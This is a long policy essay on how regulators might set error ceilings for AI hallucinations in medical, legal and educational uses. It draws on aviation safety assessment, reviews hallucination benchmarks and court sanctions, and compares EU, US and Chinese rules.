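People make medical errors too, and in some tests they make far more than AI does. In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented. In MAI-DxO, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which medical tests are worth their cost.

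The main test used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent correctly, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Doctors were right 36 percent of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 percent without them. On cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

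The doctors were generalists, while specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says the study did not establish what would happen to patients. A wrong diagnosis isn't necessarily a hallucination, because a doctor or model can reason well from misleading symptoms and still be wrong. But the difference hardly matters to a patient who gets the wrong treatment as a result.

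Comparisons of hallucination rates can be misleading. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* gives a hallucination rate of 40.6 percent for plain-language research summaries by human experts, and 9.6 percent for scientific summaries by AI. But the two groups came from different collections, and the human writers had probably added background for ordinary readers, which counts as a hallucination even when it is true.

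### Absolute or relative ceilings

A regulator could set an absolute ceiling, which is a fixed number, or a relative one, which requires the AI to do at least as well as the care it replaces. The MAI-DxO results strongly support a relative ceiling. A system that is wrong in 20 percent of emergency cases would exceed any ceiling derived from aviation. If the regulator banned it for that reason, patients might be left with doctors who are wrong 53 percent of the time. British law already makes a similar comparison by requiring a device's benefits to outweigh its foreseeable risks.

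But the result depends on who the AI is compared with. On the hardest cases, a system could be wrong 78 percent of the time and still match doctors without reference materials. The limit would be 64 percent if the comparison were with doctors who had textbooks and the internet, and presumably much lower if it were with a team of specialists. A limit set relative to local care would also be loosest where care is worst, so patients at poorly staffed clinics would get the least protection.

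Average accuracy can also improve while dangerous errors increase. Suppose that among 1,000 stroke patients, unaided doctors make 269 wrong decisions, including five in which they give a clot-dissolving drug to someone who is bleeding, the most dangerous error. With AI advice, they make 114 wrong decisions, but ten are of that kind. A trial therefore has to compare doctors with and without AI separately for each failure condition, which takes more data. To show that the most dangerous error occurs in fewer than five patients per 1,000, a trial would need about 600 suitable patients and no such error, whereas Yan and colleagues had 161.

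A regulator could combine the two kinds of ceiling by measuring how often competent, well-equipped doctors cause each failure condition and setting that rate as an absolute ceiling for everyone. The regulator should review the rate every few years, because once most doctors use AI advice, the natural comparison will be doctors who have it.

### Candidate ceilings for the four conditions

Aviation's latent failure limit suggests a ceiling of one filed visit note in 1,000 with a false entry. The best CREOLA version made a major hallucination in one note in 25, which is 40 times that ceiling. A reviewing doctor would have to catch 97.5 percent of these errors to meet the ceiling, but the doctors in the experiment with draft messages missed about two-thirds of the errors in the drafts.

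For stroke treatment, the error rate of unaided doctors can serve as a provisional limit, although a stricter limit based on specialists would be better. For administrative errors, aviation's figure for minor conditions gives a limit of one error in 1,000 messages.

False reassurance needs the formula, because none of these studies measured how often doctors or nurses cause it. Suppose the regulator again tolerates serious harm once in ten million answers, and assumes that every patient believes the reassurance and acts on it. If one in ten of them then comes to serious harm, and no other failure condition shares the budget, the ceiling is:

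10⁻⁷ ÷ (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁶

That is one answer in a million. A test would need about three million answers without an error, which is 125,000 times the 24 answers GPT-5.4 gave.

| Failure condition | Severity class | Candidate ceiling | Best measured rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry in a visit note | Hazardous | 1 in 1,000 notes | 1 in 25 notes (GPT-4, best CREOLA version) | 40-fold |
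| Wrong treatment recommendation (stroke) | Hazardous | 26.9% of decisions, the rate for unaided doctors | 11.4% (doctors with AI advice) | None overall, unknown for the most dangerous errors |
| False reassurance to a patient | Hazardous | 1 in 1 million answers | 0 in 24 answers (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | Unknown, since the true rate could be as high as 12% |
| Administrative error (routine appointment) | Minor | 1 in 1,000 messages | Not measured in these studies | Unknown |

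## Legal and educational uses

Aviation's scale mostly covers physical harm, so graded limits in law and education need their own scale. The scale below grades a loss mainly by whether anyone can undo it.

| Severity class | Legal loss | Educational loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wasted time or a small cost | A false belief that a later lesson corrects |
| Major | A fine, a weakened case, or a ruling that an appeal can reverse | A wrong grade or accusation that a review can reverse |
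| Hazardous | One person permanently loses a home, legal status or right to appeal, or spends time in prison | One person permanently loses a qualification or a university place |
| Catastrophic | One error causes many people such a loss | One error causes many people such a loss |

The class should also depend on who could catch the error before it does damage, but the regulator must not loosen the limit twice for the same safeguard. If the regulator lowers the class because a judge would probably notice the error, the formula for the ceiling has to assume that nobody will (u = 1).

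### Four legal failure conditions

An invented citation is the easiest legal error to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case. If it reaches a court, it is usually a major failure condition, because the client may have to pay for an extra hearing and the judge may stop trusting the rest of the brief.

A misdescribed real case is harder to catch than an invented one, because the citation is genuine and someone who knows the field has to compare the decision with the brief. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". It proposes testing whether each important claim has a supporting authority for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. A ruling based on a misdescribed case is major if an appeal can reverse it, and hazardous if the loser would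 be in prison while waiting for the appeal.

If a chatbot tells a tenant she has 15 days to answer an eviction notice when she has five, the court may rule without her before she learns the truth. She may also lose a remedy because she had never heard of it and didn't request it at the hearing. Both conditions are hazardous because the harm may be impossible to repair.

Advice to someone without a lawyer can contain any of these errors, with no professional to catch them. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys reviewed chatbot advice on matters including immigration, foreclosure and personal injury, and found problems in every area. Some of the advice misstated the law, but much of it was incomplete about people's options and the risks of each. A limit on false statements would not cover one immigration example, in which the chatbot asked for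 sensitive information that no confidentiality rule would protect.

People without legal training may also get worse answers to begin with. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they describe their problems in everyday words or start from popular misconceptions, and that a model will probably accept the mistaken premise and build on it. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measured result.

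The tenant's deadline can serve as a worked example of a ceiling. Suppose a regulator considers the permanent loss of a home a tenth as bad as the serious injuries in the pharmacy example, and so tolerates it ten times as often, or once in a million answers. Half of the wrong deadlines are too late (a deadline that is too early only makes people hurry), and one in five people who get a late date loses their home because of it. If nobody notices the error and no other failure condition shares the budget, the ceiling is:

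10⁻⁶ ÷ (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵

That limit is one wrong deadline in 100,000 answers, and a developer would need about 300,000 error-free answers to show that a system meets it. The least defensible input is the "tenth as bad" estimate, which no experiment could settle.

### The Stanford studies of 2024

The most quoted figures on legal hallucination come from two Stanford studies of models that are now obsolete. In the first, researchers put more than 200,000 queries to each of three general-purpose models, with questions ranging from who wrote a court opinion to whether two cases conflict. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) gives hallucination rates of 69 to 88 percent, while Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) gives 58 to 82 percent for the same project. The low end probably fell because GPT-4 was added later. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* attributes the 58 percent rate to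 that model.

The second study tested specialized research tools on just over 200 preregistered, open-ended questions. Some contained a false premise, and others concerned recent changes in the law. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17 percent of questions, and Westlaw's tool on more than 34 percent. The published article puts the highest rate at 33 percent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

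The two ranges come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much specialized tools help, though people often compare them for that purpose.

### Newer tests of legal tools

Newer results are no easier to compare. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. These evaluations are easier to interpret when matched to the failure conditions.

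*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked over 8,000 citations. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The rate fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a motion with ten citations would have a 12 percent chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 49 percent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

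Without a search tool, models usually name a case even when they can't recall the right one. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 older models to recall the authorities that courts had cited in 1,000 real opinions. None scored above 7 out of 100. For all but one model, more than 94 percent of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation. However, the instructions were to list citations directly, which did little to encourage models to abstain, and the scoring gave no credit for relevant cases that the court had not cited.

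*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on a task closer to the problem of misdescribed cases. Each of 5,314 test items was a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case blanked out, followed by several possible holdings (points of law that a court decided). In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a wrong one, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models, mostly small and cheap, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30 percent, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26 percent of the items that had a correct holding.

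When Demir accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if another model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. That is about one extra lookup for each wrong citation avoided, which most lawyers would probably accept.

Checking a finished brief is less efficient. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It caught 84.4 percent of all errors and 83.2 percent of the misdescribed cases, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its flags were correct. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the collection were bad. An ordinary brief would have fewer errors, so a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

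None of these tests separately measured how often tools got deadlines wrong, but two show how often tools miss a rule that matters. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw AI answered 58 percent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw AI reported 596 provisions that did not exist according to the reference answers, and Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions that did exist. A wrongly reported provision could lead a worker to apply for a benefit that does not exist, and a missed one could keep a worker from applying at all.

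The reference answers, which government attorneys spend over six months compiling, also had gaps. Stanford's own tool, STARA, scored 83 percent at first and 92 percent after the researchers corrected the attorneys' omissions. They did not recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so those tools may be more accurate than their scores indicate. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information.

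In *Legal Research Bench*, the strictest of the tests, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models search tools and 413 research questions written by practicing attorneys. An answer passed only if it met every one of about nine criteria and all its sources were valid. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9 percent of questions, although it earned 85.4 percent of the available points. Most failures were due to missing or wrong legal content. Only 4.3 percent of runs met every criterion but failed because of an invalid source. The average pass rate was 44.2 percent in health law but 14.9 percent in family law, where people often have no lawyer.

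Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 research questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialized tools in July 2025. The AI products earned 74 to 78 percent of the weighted points and the lawyers 69 percent. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78 to 81 percent, so an error limit based on the lawyers' performance would allow errors in more than a fifth of answers. But the lawyers gave fewer answers that scored zero. A limit on the average would hide that difference, which matters most to the client who receives a worthless answer.

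The products compared may also be better than most. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and vLex did, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The company said the test did not suit enterprise tools.

### Court filings and sanctions

*AI Hallucination Cases* is Charlotin's public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Demir reports that it contained 2,203 matters by October 19, 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

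The best-known case is still *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023. Two lawyers submitted at least six fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT, then stood by them when the court questioned them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Penalties in 2026 varied widely. One Los Angeles lawyer had to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that requires notice to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred another lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. In New York, a judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False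 AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A client can therefore lose the whole case because of an invented citation, which is an argument for a severity class above major.

The 2,203 matters include only detected cases, so nobody can calculate a hallucination rate from them. If courts catch half of all bad filings and people have made 100,000 filings with AI, the count implies that about 4.4 percent of those filings are bad. If courts catch one in ten and people have made ten million filings with AI, the same count implies about 0.2 percent.

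Both missing numbers are hard to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that more than a third of complaints in California's Santa Clara County were drafted with AI in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The mix of filers is also changing. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without lawyers brought 16.8 percent of federal civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases) in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with a long-term average of 11 percent.

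The count also depends on how hard people look. At the end of 2025, the list had an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By the following October, it had 939 from 2025 or earlier, so Charlotin had found over 200 older ones. The list includes 933 matters involving misdescribed cases, but these are harder to spot than invented ones, so it probably misses a larger share of them than of the other kinds.

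### Four educational failure conditions

In education, a factual error, such as the wrong treaty date in the earlier example, is usually minor. Its severity class should be higher when later lessons build on it. A pupil who learns that dividing by a half makes a number smaller will make mistakes throughout a year of algebra.

A pupil may learn a faulty method from a wrong worked solution and repeat the mistake on every similar problem. At least in mathematics, the mistake is easier to catch than a false fact because a program or an answer key can check the result. If the result is right but the reasoning is wrong, only a teacher who reads the steps will notice. This failure condition is minor during the term and major just before an examination.

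No study discussed so far measured how often AI tutors make either mistake, or how many pupils notice the errors or remember them. A regulator would therefore have to guess every input used to set the ceiling. The cautious assumption is again that nobody notices the errors, because pupils who could spot them would probably already know the material.

Wrongly marking an examination is a major failure if the pupil can get a review before the university fills the place, and a hazardous one if not. The closest available evidence comes from law. Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's marking with the majority view of three attorneys on 341 criteria. It wrongly failed 7.0 percent of them and wrongly passed 5.6 percent, a total error rate of 12.6 percent. The attorneys disagreed with one another slightly more often than that. But the answers it marked came from AI models, so the comparison is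 weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would mark a 16-year-old's handwritten answers.

The last condition is a false accusation of cheating, often based on a program that estimates whether AI wrote an essay. A wrong estimate isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, but a chatbot that wrongly answers yes when a teacher asks "did you write this?" puts the student in the same position. The student knows at once that the accusation is false but can't prove it. The condition is major if a review can clear the student, and hazardous if the student permanently loses their place.

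AI-text detectors vary widely in how often they flag human writing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested several on Kazakh text, and one popular public detector flagged 81.4 percent of the human-written passages. Others, with thresholds set on known human writing, flagged 0.6 to 1.4 percent but missed much of the AI-written text.

Even 1 percent is a lot over a whole degree. If a student submits 40 honest essays and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

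1 − (1 − 0.01)^40 ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent

In reality, the errors would cluster, because a student's style stays much the same from one essay to the next. Fewer students would get a flag, but some would get several, and a disciplinary panel might take the repetition as proof. In Stanford research cited in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, detectors also disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English writers.

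### Repetition and late discovery

A single false fact in homework does little harm, so a low severity tier is mostly right for such errors in education. If an AI tutor states one false fact in every 1,000 answers, a pupil who reads 20 answers a week for 36 weeks has about an even chance of meeting at least one that year.

Placing an AI tutor's errors in the low tier is harder to defend when the tutor makes the same mistake with every pupil. Pupils who pick up different errors will contradict one another in class, which will expose some of the errors. But if a class of 30 all learn the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. This is another example of the common cause problem, because the shared error also stops classmates from correcting one another.

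The effect of scale is clearer in exam marking. Suppose 4 percent of pupils finish less than two marks above a grade boundary, and an examiner wrongly takes two marks off every paper. A person who marks 300 papers would lower 12 pupils' grades, while a program that marks 500,000 would lower 20,000. The harm to each pupil is the same, but the examination board can re-mark 300 papers over a weekend and can't re-mark 500,000 that quickly.

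The fault does more harm the later the board finds it. If the board finds it before publishing the results, 20,000 pupils lose nothing. If the board finds it in November, it can correct every certificate but can't give back the university places. On the scale above, a delay of a few months moves the same fault from minor to catastrophic. A low tier therefore seems right for most tutoring answers but badly wrong for final marks and accusations.

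### Alternatives to a ceiling

Training people to check what a model tells them doesn't always work, though some lawyers and teachers would say that this training, rather than a ceiling, is the right tool. Lawyers already have a duty to read the cases they cite. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. After a court told him that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

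One case proves little, because lawyers who learned to check their citations never appear on Charlotin's list. More generally, checking finds fewer errors per hour as models improve. If one tutoring answer in 1,000 is false and each takes a minute to verify, a pupil spends almost 17 hours to find one error. Few pupils will keep that up, and the doctors in the earlier experiments missed errors that were far more common. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases, so they may be unable to check a citation even if they know they should. Teaching people to check what models tell them is worthwhile for its own sake, but it can't replace a limit on the errors that pupils and litigants have no means of finding.

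Restricting use looks better where the loss is permanent. A school could forbid any penalty that rests on a detector alone. This resembles aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and it works even if nobody knows the detector's error rate. An examination board could let a model mark papers only alongside a human examiner, and have another person settle disagreements. A legal chatbot could quote the official rule on eviction notices and give the court's telephone number instead of calculating the date.

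Restrictions on AI harm people with few alternatives. A tenant facing eviction may have nobody else to ask at ten in the evening, and she could lose her home if the AI refuses to answer, just as she could if it gives her a wrong date. The case for forbidding a function is therefore strongest where a person is available to do the job, as in marking or discipline, and weakest in legal help for people who can't afford a lawyer.

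Numerical limits remain useful where errors are easy to count, as with nonexistent court cases or wrong answers in arithmetic. But as with maximum doses, a program that can count these errors can also check every answer in live use. The table lists all eight conditions. The rates come from different tasks and use different units, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Failure condition | Candidate class | Who can detect the error | Best measured rate |
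|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation in a court filing | Major, or hazardous if it ends the client's case | Anyone with a legal database | 1.23% of citations (GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues) |
| Real case misdescribed | Major, or hazardous if the loser is in prison during the appeal | An expert who reads the decision | Wrong holding picked in 30.1% of items with no right one (Jev, Demir) |
| Missed deadline or remedy | Hazardous | Often nobody until it is too late | None for deadlines; 8% of yes-or-no answers on state law wrong (STARA, corrected, Afane and colleagues) |
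| Wrong advice to someone without a lawyer | Hazardous where a home, liberty or legal status is at stake | Often nobody until the loss | None; attorneys found problems in every area they reviewed |
| False fact taught to a learner | Minor, or major if later lessons build on it | A teacher, or the learner much later | None |
| Wrong worked solution | Minor, or major just before an examination | A program or answer key, or a teacher who reads the steps | None |
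| Wrongly marked examination | Major, or hazardous if the correction comes too late | A second examiner | None for pupils; 12.6% of criteria on AI-written legal answers (GPT-5.4, Drozdov and colleagues) |
| False accusation of cheating | Major, or hazardous if the student permanently loses their place | The student, who usually can't prove it | 0.6% of human-written passages flagged (Kazakh text, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*) |

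## Who would set and enforce the ceilings

A ceiling protects people only if some company has to meet it and some authority can act when the company doesn't. In aviation, the manufacturer answers to the FAA for a design that it can't change without another review. By contrast, a pharmacy, a law firm and a school may all build on the same language model. The model's maker can update it at any time and may not know how any of them uses it.

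### What makes aviation's limits enforceable

The table compares five features of aviation regulation with the usual arrangement for a general-purpose model. A "deployer" is an organization that puts a model to use, such as the pharmacy.

| Aviation | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|
| One applicant shows that a fixed design complies | The maker trains the model, and each deployer adds its own instructions, documents and checks |
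| The FAA approves the design before it enters service | Outside a few regulated uses, products reach people without anyone's approval |
| The approved flight manual contains the crew actions that the safety assessment relies on | Terms of use may tell people to check answers, but nobody confirms that they do |
| Manufacturers and airlines must report listed kinds of failure | Users often don't notice an error, and few have to report one |
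| Every modification needs at least a check of its effect on the safety assessment | The maker may change the model without telling deployers what changed |

The FAA wants the flight manual to contain every crew action that a manufacturer has used to justify a severity class or to limit how long a failure stays hidden. If the pharmacy's ceiling depended on a pharmacist checking each dose, the equivalent rule would make that check a condition of running the chatbot.

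Aviation also has a procedure for flying with broken equipment. The manufacturer may list equipment that can be out of service, sometimes for a limited time, if the crew takes stated precautions. By the same reasoning, the chatbot could keep giving opening hours while its dose checker was down.

The paperwork for a modification may be a single statement that the old safety assessment still applies, or a whole new plan. When one company modifies another's airplane and the original manufacturer won't release its data, the modifier may have to produce its own safety data for the changed parts and the parts they affect. A company deploying an AI model without the developer's data is worse off, because it can only test the model from outside.

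### Dividing a ceiling between maker and deployer

If the regulator made the model's maker responsible for the whole ceiling, the model would have to meet the strictest limit for any of its uses, including uses the maker didn't know about. The maker would probably forbid medical and legal use in its terms, and some deployers would ignore those terms. If a pharmacy that used the model in a chatbot were responsible for the whole ceiling, it would be responsible for a model it can't repair. But the pharmacy does choose which questions the chatbot answers, which database it reads and whether a pharmacist checks the result.

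A workable division makes the deployer responsible for the failure condition, and the maker responsible for a stated error rate on a stated task. Let m be the model's error rate on that task, and d the share of those errors that the deployer's checks miss. Let r be the rate at which errors in the deployer's own data, such as an outdated leaflet, reach the public. The total rate is then:

m × d + r

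The next table leaves out r and uses invented values for m. The first two ceilings were worked out earlier, and the third is aviation's figure for minor conditions.

| Deployer and failure condition | Ceiling | Maker's stated error rate | Share of model errors the checks may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy: wrong maximum dose | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 150 |
| Law firm's chatbot for tenants: wrong deadline | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 |
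| School: false fact in a tutoring answer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2 |

The school could manage with a light check. The law firm would need better checks than the pharmacy, even though its ceiling is looser, because in this example the model is worse at dates than at doses.

Suppose the pharmacy reserves half its ceiling for errors in its database. Then r is 1 in 300,000, and the checks can miss at most one model error in 300. If an update doubles the model's error rate to 1 in 500, the total error rate rises to 1 in 100,000, which is 50 percent over the ceiling, even though the pharmacy has changed nothing. The pharmacy's contract should therefore guarantee notice of updates and let it keep the old version until it has retested. The retest has to cover the model and the checks together, because a new version may make errors that the checks miss more often.

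The deployer is usually closer to the consequences than the maker is. A customer phones the pharmacy about an odd dose, the law firm hears that a tenant lost her case, and a teacher finds the same wrong answer in 30 exercise books. But one deployer sees too few errors to notice a trend. If errors occurred at the ceiling rate, a pharmacy that gives 1,000 dose answers a day would state a wrong daily maximum about once in 150 days. A thousand such pharmacies would produce about seven of these errors a day, and if they all reported to the maker, a doubling of the rate would be obvious within a few days. The maker needs those reports because only the maker can correct the model for everyone.

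### The EU's declared accuracy levels

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four groups, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. It prohibits some, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires transparency from others and leaves the rest unregulated. The Act's accuracy requirement applies only to high-risk systems.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. The annex lists marking students' work and helping judges research the law, but not helping a law firm with its own research or answering homework questions. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

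Under Article 15, in the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The Act doesn't set a number for that level. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must state in the instructions for use what the level is and how it measured it.

Article 9 comes closer to aviation. It requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The remaining risk must also be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, which resembles the British authority's separate limits for each catastrophic failure condition and for all of them together. But the Act leaves the figures to the provider, or to technical standards that mostly don't exist yet.

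A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Partly because of that delay, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July, postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for the purposes in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and those for regulated products start on August 2, 2028. No company has to declare an accuracy level under Article 15 yet.

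Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A maker that improves its model every few months will probably lose the exemption quickly, while one that leaves an older, less accurate model in place could keep it.

The Act also divides duties between providers and deployers. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. A deployer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use.

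In those cases, the original provider must share its documentation and the known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave a deployer without this information, like the airplane modifier who lacks the manufacturer's data. The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, which may close part of that gap.

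Enforcement is also divided between the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and national authorities, which supervise most of the others. If a pharmacy's chatbot runs on another company's model, the authority that hears about a wrong dose may have no power to order a change to the model.

### American proposals and China's fixed pass rate

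The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In August, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper isn't binding, so it sets no accuracy level and doesn't require anyone to declare one.

The FDA's paper proposes assessing risk on two axes, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). One is how consequential a wrong output would be, which is similar to severity in aviation. The other is how independently the device acts, which partly determines whether anyone could catch the error in time. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this structure but wants the FDA to refine it and to exclude software that isn't legally a device.

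The outcome is still open. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, whose advice varies widely, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the respondents. Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that could do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

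China sets a numerical limit for generative AI services offered to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks, and the service must pass once with human reviewers and once with automatic checks.

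The standard also requires a service to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer, tested on at least 300 questions of each kind. The 5 percent limit is a ceiling on wrongful refusals, like the one suggested earlier for the pharmacy.

But the 90 percent figure has little to do with hallucination. Most of the 31 risks are things like subversion, discrimination, obscenity and invasion of privacy. "False and harmful information" counts against every service. Gross scientific or factual error is a separate risk that counts only against services with higher safety requirements, such as medical and financial information. For general accuracy, the standard requires "technical measures" to reduce errors but sets no rate. An assessor checks that the company's technical documents include these measures.

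Even for a medical chatbot, the number gives weak protection. The question bank needs only 20 questions on gross inaccuracy, or 1 percent of the minimum total. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and the chatbot could get all ten wrong and still score 99 percent. The same problem arises when wrong doses are averaged with answers about opening hours.

The standard is also only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T 45654 indicates, though it supports the registration of services with the authorities. Its translators at Georgetown University say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the intense competition and rapid updates in China's AI industry. Xu (2026), in *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, concludes that neither China nor the EU has a legal response aimed specifically at hallucination, and that China's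 measures are easier to put into practice than the EU's.

### Monitoring after release

A test before release can't cover later updates or new kinds of questions, so someone has to keep measuring the error rate. Suppose 1 percent of the pharmacy's answers about side effects are wrong, and the pharmacy wants to know if an update has doubled that to 2 percent. Each month, a pharmacist checks a random sample of answers and raises an alarm if the number of errors reaches a set level.

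| Answers checked | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm (rate still 1%) | Chance of detecting the doubling | Pharmacist's time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 14% | 3 hours |
| 500 | 10 | 3% | 54% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5% | 85% | 33 hours |
| 2,000 | 29 | 3% | 97% | 67 hours |

About 1,000 answers a month is a reasonable compromise. A sample of 100 would miss the doubling six times out of seven. These figures assume the pharmacy already knows the old rate. If it has to estimate the rates before and after the update, it needs about 1,800 answers from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

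Checking a sample of answers by hand can't enforce a strict ceiling. A pharmacist would have to check 1.5 million answers, which would take 50,000 hours, to notice a doubling of the wrong-dose rate from one in 150,000 as reliably as in the 1,000-answer case. Software therefore has to check doses against the official database.

A retest after an update can take less work if both versions answer the same questions. Suppose the pharmacy asks each version 10,000 questions, and the answers differ in substance on 200. The pharmacist reads only those 200 pairs and counts how often the new version is worse. This shows whether the update did harm, but it doesn't reveal errors that both versions share.

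Existing rules are vague about which updates need a retest. The Chinese standard requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define "important". Aviation requires at least a written impact assessment for every change, which would suit language models better. Every update should also go through automatic tests, and experts should review a sample of outputs whenever those tests show a shift. The maker should do this before release, and the deployer should repeat the part that concerns its own failure conditions.

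Incident reports can reveal rare, severe errors that sampling misses. Under the AI Act, a deployer must immediately report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities. But a serious incident involves actual harm, so a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time wouldn't count. Regulators should want reports of near misses too, because they are more common than injuries and give earlier warning. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, and could include near-miss reporting in it.

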